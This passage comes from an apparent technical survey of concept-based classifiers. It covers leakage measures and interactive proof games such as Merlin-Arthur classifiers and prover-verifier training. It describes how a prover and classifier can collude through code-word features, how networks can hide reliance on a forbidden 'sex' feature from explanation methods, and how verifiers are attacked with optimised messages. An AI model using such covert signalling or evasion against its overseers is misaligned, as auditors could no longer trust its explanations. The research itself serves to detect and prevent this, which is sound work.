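The annotations also give a rough idea of how well the concepts should predict the label. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on each image's annotations, without an encoder. The best one identified the correct species in 37.5% of test images, whereas common concept-based models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict limit, because annotation errors lower it and an encoder may legitimately record gradations that yes-or-no annotations cannot. Leakage is one possible explanation for such a large gap.

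Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the annotated value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*<sub>i</sub> the encoder's score for it and *Y* the label, with I for mutual information. Task leakage means that the score tells more about the label than the concept itself does:

I(*Ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *Y*) > I(*C*<sub>i</sub>; *Y*).

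Inter-concept leakage means that the score tells more about some other concept *j* than the annotation of concept *i* does:

I(*Ĉ*<sub>i</sub>; *C*<sub>j</sub>) > I(*C*<sub>i</sub>; *C*<sub>j</sub>).

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate task leakage with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to predict the recorded gender. In their illustration, the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps to identify men. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that half the people are young, half are men, and age reveals nothing about gender. The encoder gives these scores for "young":

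| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Not young | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the encoder classifies everyone's age correctly, so it passes the accuracy test. But each score occurs in only one of the four groups, so the score provides the full bit of information about gender, while the annotation "young" provides none. Someone who reads "young 0.95" will take it as a confident statement about age and won't notice that it also gives the gender.

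Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage for the whole list of scores at once. With **c** for the annotations and **ĉ** for the scores, they define it as

I(*Y*; **ĉ** | **c**) = H(*Y* | **c**) − H(*Y* | **ĉ**, **c**).

The measure of leakage is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the annotations are known, minus what remains once the scores are also known. In the example it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Estimating it takes two classifiers, one trained on the annotations and the other on the annotations plus the scores. Each remaining uncertainty, or entropy, is estimated as the average of −log *p* over test images, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. These probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. On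 artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates fell as the leakage fell in nearly all settings. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable classifiers. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information and shows how large the method's error can be.

A shuffled-label test helps distinguish leakage from this kind of error. The auditor shuffles the class labels among images with identical annotations and repeats the whole estimate. In the example, the auditor shuffles the genders among the young people and, separately, among the others. This keeps the link between annotations and labels but removes any further link between scores and labels, so the new estimate should be close to zero. If the original estimate isn't clearly higher than the new one, it isn't evidence of leakage. With many concepts, few images share all their annotations, so the test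 works best on a few concepts at a time.

None of this works with the species votes. Each species has its own list, so the votes determine the label and H(*Y* | **c**) is zero. The measured leakage is therefore also zero, whatever the encoder does.

### The LEAK score

Debole and colleagues use a score that needs no probability estimates. It relies on the idea that concepts with little bearing on the label shouldn't predict it well. For *k* concepts, the steps are:

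1. Correlate each annotated concept with the label, and sort the concepts from the weakest correlation to the strongest.
2. For each ℓ from 1 to *k*, train two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts. One uses the annotations and the other uses the encoder's scores.
3. Compute gap<sub>ℓ</sub>, the F1 score of the second classifier minus that of the first. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.)
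4. Set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps, and divide by the largest value that the average could have.

As a formula,

LEAK = (1 / (*k* *Z*)) Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> max(gap<sub>ℓ</sub>, 0),

where *Z* is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers that use the annotations. A score of 0 means that the encoder's scores never predict the label better than the annotations do, and 1 is the maximum.

The encoder above can illustrate how LEAK is calculated, with "young" as the first concept and "necktie" as the second. The annotation "young" allows only a guess at gender, for an F1 of 0.50. A cut-off at 0.9 on the score gets three of the four groups right, for an F1 of 0.73 when averaged over men and women. If adding "necktie" raises the annotation F1 to 0.80 and the score F1 to 0.87, the gaps between them are 0.23 with one concept and 0.07 with two. *Z* is then 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and LEAK is 0.30 / (2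 × 0.35), or about 0.43.

A linear classifier can't get all four groups right from the "young" score, but a nonlinear one can. LEAK may therefore miss information that Arthur, a nonlinear network, could use, so an auditor should repeat the test with a classifier of Arthur's type. LEAK can also be low because the scores are useless. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-rendered solids, one model had a LEAK of only 0.06, but its label predictions were close to random.

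Inter-concept leakage has its own measures. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict every annotated concept from all the scores, and record how much each score contributes to each prediction. If *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of score *i*'s usefulness that goes to concept *j*, its disentanglement is

*D*<sub>i</sub> = 1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>k</sub> *P*<sub>ij</sub>.

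This measure is 1 if the score helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Some concepts, such as baldness and beards, tend to occur together, which can lower the result even for an accurate encoder. A second measure, the oracle impurity score, allows for this by comparing the contributions with those found when the annotations are the input.

### Leakage in current models

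Saralajew and colleagues froze several trained models and fitted a linear classifier to their concept scores, then fitted another to the same scores rounded to "present" or "absent". The models included a concept embedding model (CEM), which keeps a vector for each concept in addition to the visible score, and the encoder restricted to small patches.

| Model | Trained on | Its own species accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
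|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Image annotations | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Image annotations | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Patch encoder | Image annotations | – | 25.2% | 21.8% |
| Standard CBM | Species votes | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Species votes | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Patch encoder | Species votes | – | 42.8% | 46.0% |

With image annotations, about 15 points of the CEM's accuracy come from its hidden vectors rather than its visible scores. A classifier fitted to those vectors reaches 68.6%. NCV can't gain accuracy this way as long as its encoder passes on only one number per concept, so the last two columns matter more here. Rounding the CEM's scores lowers accuracy by another 13 points, so the decimals contained a good deal of species information.

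Rounding concept values to zero or one, which researchers often propose as a way to prevent leakage, does not always prevent it. It would work in the "young" example. But with the species votes, rounding lowers the accuracy of the standard model and the CEM by less than one point, because a list of 112 zeros and ones can identify the species by itself.

A further test needs no concept annotations. The auditor rounds the model's own scores, feeds them back in as if a person had entered them, and sees whether accuracy changes. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used it to explain a strange result on drawings of fictional robots, which models had to sort into two types by their body parts. When CLIP had supplied the concept labels for training, replacing uncertain scores with the true values made most models worse:

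| Model | Before corrections | After correcting all uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| ProbCBM (concepts as probability distributions) | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| ECBM (concepts and label trained jointly) | 83.8% | 72.9% |
| CEM | 84.8% | 84.8% |

Accuracy fell by similar amounts when the models received their own rounded answers, so the content of the corrections didn't cause the drop. The models had relied on information in the raw scores that rounding removes. The CEM lost little accuracy because only about 5% of the robots needed a correction. With correct concept labels and a complete concept list, the same kind of correction raised the standard CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

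CLIP's cosines have no natural boundary between "present" and "absent", so applying this test to them requires choosing a cut-off for each phrase first.

### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photograph could influence each bird concept score. When the network used the whole image, a linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score came from a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9. Concept accuracy, measured against the votes, also fell, from 95.8% with the whole image to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2% with the three patch sizes, since a tiny patch can't show a shape or a pattern. Training the 33-pixel version on both the concepts and the species label raised the classifier's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4%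 to 70.6%.

A small patch can still be the wrong one. Using CUB's marked positions for 15 body parts, the researchers checked whether the patch behind each score was within about 34 pixels of the part the concept names, on images 224 pixels wide. They counted only cases where the concept was present, the part was visible and the encoder got the concept right. For the encoder trained on species votes, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The head is very distinctive of the species, and the encoder often used it to score concepts about other parts of the body. Training on image annotations raised the figures to 46% for body concepts and 39% for wing concepts, but tail concepts reached only 8% and leg concepts 4%.

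Most encoders don't show which patch produced a score, so an auditor can instead blur the part a concept describes and compare the drop in the score with the drop after blurring a random area or an unrelated part. Blurring the described part lowered the patch encoder's scores, which range from −1 to 1, by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than random blurring did. The test also showed the encoder's dependence on the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, whereas blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

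The CEM's concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, 0.017 more than after random blurring. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. This failure is particularly bad for an auditor because the concept scores stay almost the same when the evidence disappears and the decision changes.

Earlier studies that Saralajew and colleagues cite found similar results. In one, masking parts of the bird changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the masked part was relevant to the concept. In another, label-free models kept 87–90% of a concept's score after its region was deleted.

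Some designs try to tie concepts to the right region during training. Prototype-grounded concept models, published in 2026, compare segmented parts of an image with stored examples of each concept. But on CUB they ran without a segmentation model and treated the whole photograph as one part, so those results don't show whether the design ties bird concepts to the right region.

Blurring also works for CLIP scores. If a photograph shows a fedora at a rodeo, blurring the hat should lower the "fedora" score much more than the "rodeo" score. Concepts such as overall size have no single location, and Saralajew and colleagues left them out.

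### When another model supplies the concept labels

Human annotation is expensive, so many builders get their concept labels from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Debole and colleagues tested CLIP, Grounding DINO (which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes) and LLaVA (which answers questions about images) against existing annotations. Label quality depended heavily on the dataset. On birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall, so nearly all of its "present" labels were right and it missed few. On the portraits, the best model, LLaVA, reached 69% and 67%. On the simple rendered solids of Shapes3d, the best model, CLIP, reached only 32% and 30%, perhaps because such images were rare in its training data. CLEVR-Hans has similar scenes, so CLIP labels may be unreliable there too.

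They then trained concept-based models with each kind of label. All of them predicted gender well on the portraits:

| Model | Source of concept labels | F1 for gender | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| LaBo | CLIP similarity | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP similarity | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

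The models with machine-made labels match or beat the standard CBM at classifying gender, even though their concepts are much worse. Several AUC values are oddly below 0.5, which is what random scores would get, so the AUCs are safer to read as a ranking than as exact values.

The prompt may explain the results in the LLaVA row. Each prompt stated the image's class before the question about the concept. Being told that a portrait shows a man may influence LLaVA's answer about lipstick, for example, and the concept annotations then contain information about the class before training starts. The same effect may have raised LLaVA's 92% precision on birds. Anyone who buys or generates concept labels should check that the labeller never saw the class.

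The bird results look better, with a LEAK of 0.10 for the standard model and at most 0.02 for the rest. But if the bird annotations are the usual species votes, the classifier that uses them has a built-in advantage, so low LEAK values are to be expected.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that add a layer of concept scores and a classifier to a frozen image network. They replaced the concept directions with random, meaningless ones. On CIFAR-100, models with the usual concept sets classified images only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

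The reason is that enough random directions preserve everything in the image vector. Suppose the vectors *a* lie in an *m*-dimensional space with basis *U*, and the scores are *c* = *Pa*, where *P* has at least *m* random rows. Then

*a* = *U*(*PU*)<sup>+</sup>*c*,

where <sup>+</sup> denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. A classifier can undo the concept layer and use the original vector. Named phrases allow the same trick if they point in enough different directions, and NCV's list of 10,000 phrases is much longer than a CLIP vector, which typically has several hundred entries. High accuracy from the full encoding therefore says almost nothing about whether the names are right.

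To expose bad concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with the correct rule from concepts to classes. They used artificial images of a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture, in 36 classes. The trained classifier was at least 99% accurate in every setting, but the fixed rule was not:

| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
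|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on task images | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels on very different images | 77% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 98% |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 78% |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. Random labelling errors did little damage because they average out in training, but the network can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as labelling every picture of water "boat". The paper shows that the more the labelling errors correlate with the network's features, the more training goes wrong. An auditor can measure this correlation on a sample with correct labels.

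For concepts learned from a borrowed dataset, the second row of the table, the researchers offer a warning sign that needs no concept labels from the task. They train a classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task images using the network's vectors. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the distance between the two sets as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In their experiments, the correlation between this distance and the additional concept error on the new images was above 0.9.

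### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage would make many concept-based models useless. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't among its concepts. A concept set is complete if the image adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known, or I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *X* is the image, *Y* is the label and *C* is the set of concepts. Real concept sets are rarely complete, so an accurate model needs information that the concepts leave out.

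The main experiment classifies birds using only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model that adds 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%, with nearly the same concept AUC (0.937, compared with 0.939 for the bottleneck).

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the additional values supply the label information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting it. To encourage this, training includes a second loss, the label error after replacing all the concept scores with their annotations. With this loss, corrections improved the hybrid model's accuracy, and the model weighted the concepts much as the non-leaky model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each class. Two non-leaky models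 that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the second loss shared 2.0 with the non-leaky model.

Skirzyński and colleagues' results on robot images support half of this argument. Their annotators' list covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images. Even after every concept was perfectly corrected, the standard CBM correctly classified 77% of robots with an unlisted foot and 92% of the others, so incomplete lists do reduce accuracy. But allowing leakage doesn't guarantee that a model makes up for the missing concepts. The three models that can pass additional information to the label failed to beat an ordinary network, which reached 88%. The CEM's hidden vectors did contain the missing foot shape, but in a form that a classifier trained on the listed feet couldn't reliably use.

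Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations from a hybrid model are partial, but replies that a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept set can't fully explain its predictions either. The two cases still differ for someone who has to verify a decision. The non-leaky model is wrong more often, but a reader can trace each of its decisions, including the mistakes, to the listed concepts. In the hybrid model, every listed concept may be correct and the label may still depend on 500 unnamed numbers. The defence is therefore adequate for a doctor who wants an accurate assistant that accepts corrections, but not for an auditor who has to show that the named evidence was enough.

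A builder who needs the accuracy can put the additional information in separate entries marked as unnamed, or find out what it represents and add the missing concepts. Leakage hidden inside a score called "young" is worse, because a certificate could include it without anyone noticing.

### Pass and fail criteria

These tests measure an encoder on a sample of images and don't prove that it will behave the same way elsewhere. Suitable thresholds depend on the task, so the criteria below compare the encoder with a baseline. An encoder that fails on accuracy or location needs better labels or a shorter concept list before the game starts. One that fails only on leakage may still be useful as a classifier, but its certificates can't show that the named concepts were sufficient.

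| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual images | For each concept, the scores agree with image-level labels about as well as a second annotator would | Agreement is high with class-level labels and much lower with image-level ones |
| Leakage | The scores predict the label about as well as the annotations do, and the leakage estimate is no higher than after shuffling | The scores predict the label much better than the annotations do, or accuracy falls when the model receives its own rounded scores |
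| Location | Blurring the named part lowers the score clearly more than blurring a random or unrelated part | The score hardly moves, or it falls most when some other part is blurred |
| Fixed rule, where the rule is known | The rule is about as accurate on the encoder's scores as a trained classifier | The trained classifier is accurate and the rule is not |
| Source of the labels | The labeller never saw the class, and its errors on a checked sample follow no pattern | The prompt named the class, or the same error recurs on similar images |

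## Setting up the game so that the provers cannot cheat

Even if an encoder passes all of these tests, the certificates of a classifier that uses it can be meaningless, because Merlin decides which scores Arthur sees. The simplest arrangement has no Morgana. Merlin selects some features, Arthur predicts the label from them, and training rewards both for correct predictions. Researchers who used this arrangement to find the words that decide a text's label noticed that the two players could reach high accuracy with worthless evidence.

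### How a helper and a classifier can collude

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 photographs of each. All 200 show sea and sky, every boat photograph also shows a hull, and every island photograph also shows a beach. Merlin may send Arthur one feature per photograph, and he sends the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Arthur learns that sea means "boat" and sky means "island", and he classifies all 200 correctly. Yet the sea and the sky each appear in all 100 boat photographs and all 100 island photographs, so each feature has a precision of 50% and provides no information about the class.

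Merlin sees the whole photograph, works out the class himself and tells Arthur by using "sea" and "sky" as code words. Arthur can identify a boat perfectly from Merlin's selection of the sea, even though the presence of sea in the photograph gives no information about the class. Someone who reads the certificate will assume that the sea itself was the evidence.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example for text, in which the selector sends a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other.

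Wäldchen and colleagues also measured how much of the label travels this way. For *K* classes and an error rate *P*<sub>e</sub>, they define the cooperative information as

H(class | the image contains the feature) − [H<sub>b</sub>(*P*<sub>e</sub>) + *P*<sub>e</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1)],

or zero if this is negative. The first term is the uncertainty left to someone who knows only that the image contains the feature. The bracket, in which H<sub>b</sub> is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, is the most uncertainty that can remain once someone knows which feature Merlin selected. For the boats and islands it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so the code carries the entire label. On handwritten digits from 1 to 5, Merlin and Arthur playing alone kept the error rate low with small masks, although the selected pixels became less and less informative. When Morgana joined and Arthur resisted her at least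 95% of the time, the cooperative information fell to zero and the error rate at small mask sizes went up. Some of the earlier accuracy had come from the code.

Concept encodings make such a code easy to build. CLIP scores every image on all 10,000 phrases, so Merlin can select any phrase for any image. He could reserve "candle" for school buses and "fedora" for coffee mugs, and a single phrase would be enough to identify any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

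### What the adversary changes

Now let Morgana send features of the same photographs, without telling Arthur who sent what. The strategies then change step by step:

| Step | Merlin sends (boat / island) | Morgana sends (boat / island) | Arthur's rule | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Morgana joins | sea / sky | sky / sea | sea → boat, sky → island | 100% | 0% |
| 2. Arthur stops trusting both | sea / sky | sky / sea | sea or sky → don't know | 0% | 100% |
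| 3. Merlin changes his evidence | hull / beach | sky / sea | hull → boat, beach → island, otherwise don't know | 100% | 100% |

Morgana beats the code by swapping its two words. Arthur now receives "sea" for islands as often as for boats, so he does best to abstain on it, and Merlin gains nothing by sending it. Merlin has to find features that Arthur can safely accept. A hull is safe because the provers can omit features but not invent them, so Morgana cannot send a hull from a photograph that doesn't contain one.

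Real features rarely separate the classes this well. Suppose ten of the island photographs also show a boat. Morgana sends the hull from those ten, and Arthur wrongly answers "boat". Soundness drops to 95%, and the precision of "hull" drops to 100 out of 110, or 91%. If Arthur stopped accepting hulls, soundness would return to 100%, but completeness would fall to 50% unless the boats had some other distinctive feature. On some unusual datasets, Arthur can rely on uninformative features and still make few errors, even against a perfect Morgana, so the bound on mutual information needs an assumption about the data.

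### Why Arthur may abstain

If Arthur could not abstain, he would have to choose a class when shown "sky". If he answered "boat", Morgana could send the sky from every island image and always win, and if he answered "island", she could do the same with every boat image. If he tossed a coin, he would be wrong half the time. So his soundness could never exceed 50%, however good his other rules were. With 1,000 equally common classes and one feature that all images share, it could never exceed 0.1%.

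Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness to recognising partly hidden objects. Covering part of a boat shouldn't make it look like an island, but if the whole boat is covered, the right answer is "don't know".

The drawback, as in step 2, is that Arthur can be perfectly sound by never answering. Experiments show milder versions of this. When Turan and colleagues ran the game on the pixels of ImageNet photographs, soundness was 99.65% but completeness only 35.06%. With very small masks, Wäldchen and colleagues found that Arthur tended to stop identifying one of two digits while remaining accurate on the other. An average completeness of around 50% can hide this difference.

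The two measures also don't determine how often both conditions hold for the same image. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, Merlin succeeds and Morgana fails on between 80% of the images, if no image violates both conditions, and 90%, if the same images violate both. An auditor who has the result for each image can count these images directly.

### From a game for each class to three players

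Chang and colleagues introduced the adversary for classifying text. In their design, each class has its own two generators and discriminator. For the class "positive review", one generator selects words from positive reviews and the other from negative reviews. Both try to convince the discriminator that their words came from a positive review, and the discriminator tries to tell which words did.

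Their analysis shows why a comma is a poor choice in this game. Suppose the first generator selects a word in a share *f* of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share *q* of negative ones. The opposing generator's best reply is to select it in a share min(*f*, *q*) of negative reviews. If commas occur in 95% of both kinds of review, the opponent can match any use of them. But if "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the opponent can select it in at most 5% of negative reviews. The first generator therefore does best with words that are more common in its own class.

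The proof assumes that the players play perfectly, that words occur independently of each other within a class, and that the generators select each word independently. Wäldchen and colleagues object that real words are correlated and that their importance depends on their neighbours, as in "not excellent". Chang and colleagues used ordinary reviews in their experiments, with mixed results. On book reviews, with about a fifth of the text selected, 69% of the words chosen by the adversarial version matched the stated pros or cons, compared with 55% for a purely cooperative selector. On the aroma of beers, the adversarial version did worse, at 50% compared with 71%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the human annotations for aroma often mixed praise and criticism.

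*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) deals with collusion by giving the text that the selector leaves out to an opposing classifier. If a selector sent the sea and left out the hull, the opponent would recognise the boat. The selector must therefore remove all the telling evidence. This would be hard with a list of 10,000 overlapping phrases, because "hats" would remain after "fedora" was removed. Wäldchen and colleagues also construct four film reviews that defeat the design. The selector uses the word "The" to signal that the meaning of the rest is reversed. Each selected passage occurs once in a positive and once in a negative review, yet the cooperating classifier is always right and the opponent can only guess.

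Anil and colleagues use a single prover that argues for a given answer whether or not it is correct. With many classes, the prover would argue for a randomly chosen one, so on ImageNet it would support the correct class in only one in 1,000 attempts. Chang and colleagues' design would need 3,000 players on ImageNet, although players can share network weights.

The Merlin-Arthur classifier has one Merlin, one Morgana and one Arthur for all classes. Merlin always supports the correct class, so users get a usable certificate for every image. Arthur can reuse what he learns about edges or corners for every class, and he can exploit the fact that each image has only one label. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) offer a broader framework that covers earlier protocols of this kind and adds new ones, which they test on small graphs and on checking code with language models.

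### Who has to commit first

Anil and colleagues asked when such a game leads to honest checking. They analysed yes-or-no questions in which the prover always argues for "yes" and the verifier tries to answer correctly. Each player chooses a strategy, which for a neural network means fixing its weights. The outcome depends on who chooses first and on when the players learn the input and its label. For each possible order, they studied the equilibria, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who chooses first takes the other's best reply into account.

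| Order of choices | What happens at equilibrium | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, with the input revealed later (two orders) | The verifier's rule is complete and sound | None |
| Both at once, then the input | A complete and sound rule is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover | Coordination problem |
| Prover, then verifier, then the input | The prover reveals nothing | Flood-the-zone |
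| Any order in which the verifier knows the input before choosing (four orders) | The verifier picks a constant answer | Trivial verifier |

A verifier that already has the input and its label can adopt the rule "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is correct, without learning to check anything.

A prover that has to commit first does better by being uninformative, a strategy called flood-the-zone after a disinformation tactic. The prover's loss is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If half of the correct answers are "yes" and the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier will respond with *p* = 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and *p* = 0 when it is "no", so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover always sends the same empty message, the verifier can do no better than *p* = 0.5, and the prover's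 loss is only 1.

In the coordination problem, the verifier ignores the messages and the prover has no reason to make them useful. Neither gains by changing alone.

When the verifier commits first, the prover can choose its best reply and exploit any gap in the verifier's rule, so the verifier does best with a rule that is complete and sound. The theorem assumes that such a rule is available, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that for many classification problems no perfect rule exists once the size of the certificate is limited.

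Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a similar verifier-first result for language models that solve maths problems. They also show that training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate. A model trained with the ordinary game solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only to be correct. When a separate model rewrote the finished solutions in a checkable form, accuracy was 56.9%, though Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

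In practice, training alternates between small updates to the provers and to the verifier, so no player fully commits first. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained system has reached a good equilibrium, so Anil and colleagues stress-test the finished verifier.

### The blue-plus task

The test uses 10 × 10 images made of red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign three pixels wide. The task is to decide whether the plus is blue. The prover sees the whole image and sends a message of 32 numbers. The verifier can look at only parts of the image and uses the message to decide where to look.

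The two networks learned a sensible procedure without instructions. If there was a blue plus, the prover sent its position, and the verifier checked there and accepted. If there was none, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier checked the patch and rejected it.

The verifier might have done well in training by recognising some quirk in the prover's false messages instead of checking the image. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They continued to train the prover against it, and they directly adjusted the 32 numbers in the prover's message for each image to make the verifier accept. For comparison, they also attacked a verifier whose prover had always argued for the correct answer.

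| Prover during training | Attack on the frozen verifier | Blue pluses accepted | Other images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues for "blue plus" | Further training of the prover | 100% | 100% |
| Always argues for "blue plus" | Directly optimised messages | 100% | 99% |
| Always argues for the correct answer | Either | 100% | 0% |

(The paper calls the last measure both "precision" and "specificity". Only specificity fits, because a verifier that accepts every blue plus cannot have a precision of zero.)

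The verifier trained with a purely helpful prover was never trained on false messages, and the attacks fooled it every time. For the other verifier, Anil and colleagues report the best of four training runs, at the point in training where it best resisted the optimised messages. They note that its performance fluctuated throughout. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a robust verifier, but not that it usually does.

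NCV restricts its provers more tightly because Morgana can select scores but cannot alter them. The equivalent attack would freeze Arthur and search for the most misleading selection for each image.

### Trying to hide a forbidden feature

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a company could use collusion to conceal discrimination. They first removed "marital status" and "relationship", which are closely tied to sex, from a set of census records. They then trained Arthur on the records to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show one feature per person, and they penalized him whenever that feature was "sex". In the runs that required soundness, they gave resistance to Morgana about two thirds of the weight in Arthur's training and considered only versions with a soundness of at least 90%.

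| Soundness required? | Penalty for showing "sex" | What Merlin does | Accuracy with Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Shows "sex" | High |
| No | 3.5 | Shows "education" for men and "hours per week" for women | High, but Morgana can swap the two |
| Yes | 3.5 | Shows "sex" and pays the penalty | High |
| Yes | 10 | Hides "sex" | 45% |

The second row shows the boat-and-island code in real data. The census records education and working hours for everyone, so Merlin could reveal a person's sex by choosing which of the two to show. Once Arthur had to resist Morgana, Merlin could still discriminate openly, but he failed when he hid the sex feature. The researchers describe 45% as close to chance. Since "don't know" counts as a failure, a figure below 50% doesn't mean that Arthur's actual answers were worse than coin tosses.

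Ordinary explanation methods were easier to fool. The researchers trained standard networks on the same task with a penalty for giving "sex" a high relevance score. The networks were about 98% accurate, and none of six popular methods highlighted "sex" strongly. Networks without access to "sex" reached 75%, so the penalized networks must have been using it.

When the researchers put the two removed features back, accuracy rose to 71% even under the largest penalty, mostly because Merlin showed "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". "Relationship" is informative about sex, so this was not a failure of the game. Someone still has to decide whether a company may use that feature.

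The experiment was also easy for Morgana, because each certificate had one feature and she had only about a dozen options for each person. The experiment doesn't show that a trained Morgana would find a code spread over 32 concepts out of 10,000.

### Why Arthur sees one certificate at a time

Arthur could instead see both provers' evidence together. This is how debate works, a format that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two opponents argue before a judge. Morgana could then point out what Merlin had left out. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample that uses pairs of numbers. Four images with invented features A to D work the same way:

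| Image | Features | Class | Merlin shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | boat | A |
| 2 | B, C | island | B |
| 3 | C, D | boat | C |
| 4 | D, A | island | D |

Every feature occurs in one boat and one island, so each has a precision of 50% and provides no information about the class. Arthur can still classify every image correctly in a debate. If he sees two different features, only one image contains both, and he names its class. If he sees only one, he looks up the image for which Merlin would show it. For image 1, Merlin shows A. If Morgana shows B, only image 1 contains both. If she repeats A or shows nothing, Arthur looks up A and finds image 1. Morgana cannot win, so completeness and soundness are both 100%.

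The code fails when Arthur has to judge each certificate separately. For image 1, Morgana sends B, which Arthur takes to mean image 2, and he answers "island". The same trick works on all four images, so soundness is 0%.

The counterexample shows that high completeness and soundness in a debate don't guarantee that Merlin's features are informative by themselves. Guaranteeing this would require further assumptions about the data or about how Arthur decides. The counterexample doesn't show that debate leads to wrong answers, since Arthur is right about every image, or that real systems would learn such a code. A and B together still identify a boat, so someone auditing a debate could reasonably check the pair, but couldn't rely on Merlin's feature alone.

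## What high completeness and soundness prove

Completeness and soundness measure Arthur's answers. A reader of a certificate also needs to know whether other images with the same selected concepts would have the same label. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, high completeness and soundness guarantee that they would. The strength of the guarantee depends on two quantities that are usually impossible to measure. Depending on their values, it covers nearly all the information about the label or none of it.

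### From average precision to information

The precision of a certificate is the share of the images containing it that have the same label as the image it came from. Average precision is the mean of this share over all images, each with the certificate that Merlin selects for it. Let *M*(*x*) be Merlin's certificate for image *x*, *Y*(*x*) the label of *x*, and *x*′ a second image drawn independently from the same distribution. Then

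Pr(*M*) = E<sub>x</sub>[ P<sub>x′</sub>( *Y*(*x*′) = *Y*(*x*) | *M*(*x*) ⊆ *x*′ ) ],

where *M*(*x*) ⊆ *x*′ means that *x*′ has the same values as *x* for every selected feature.

The example again has 100 boats and 100 islands, with a boat also visible in ten of the island photographs. Merlin sends the hull for every boat and the beach for every island. The hull's precision is still 91%. The beach appears only in islands, so its precision is 100%, and the average precision is 95.5%.

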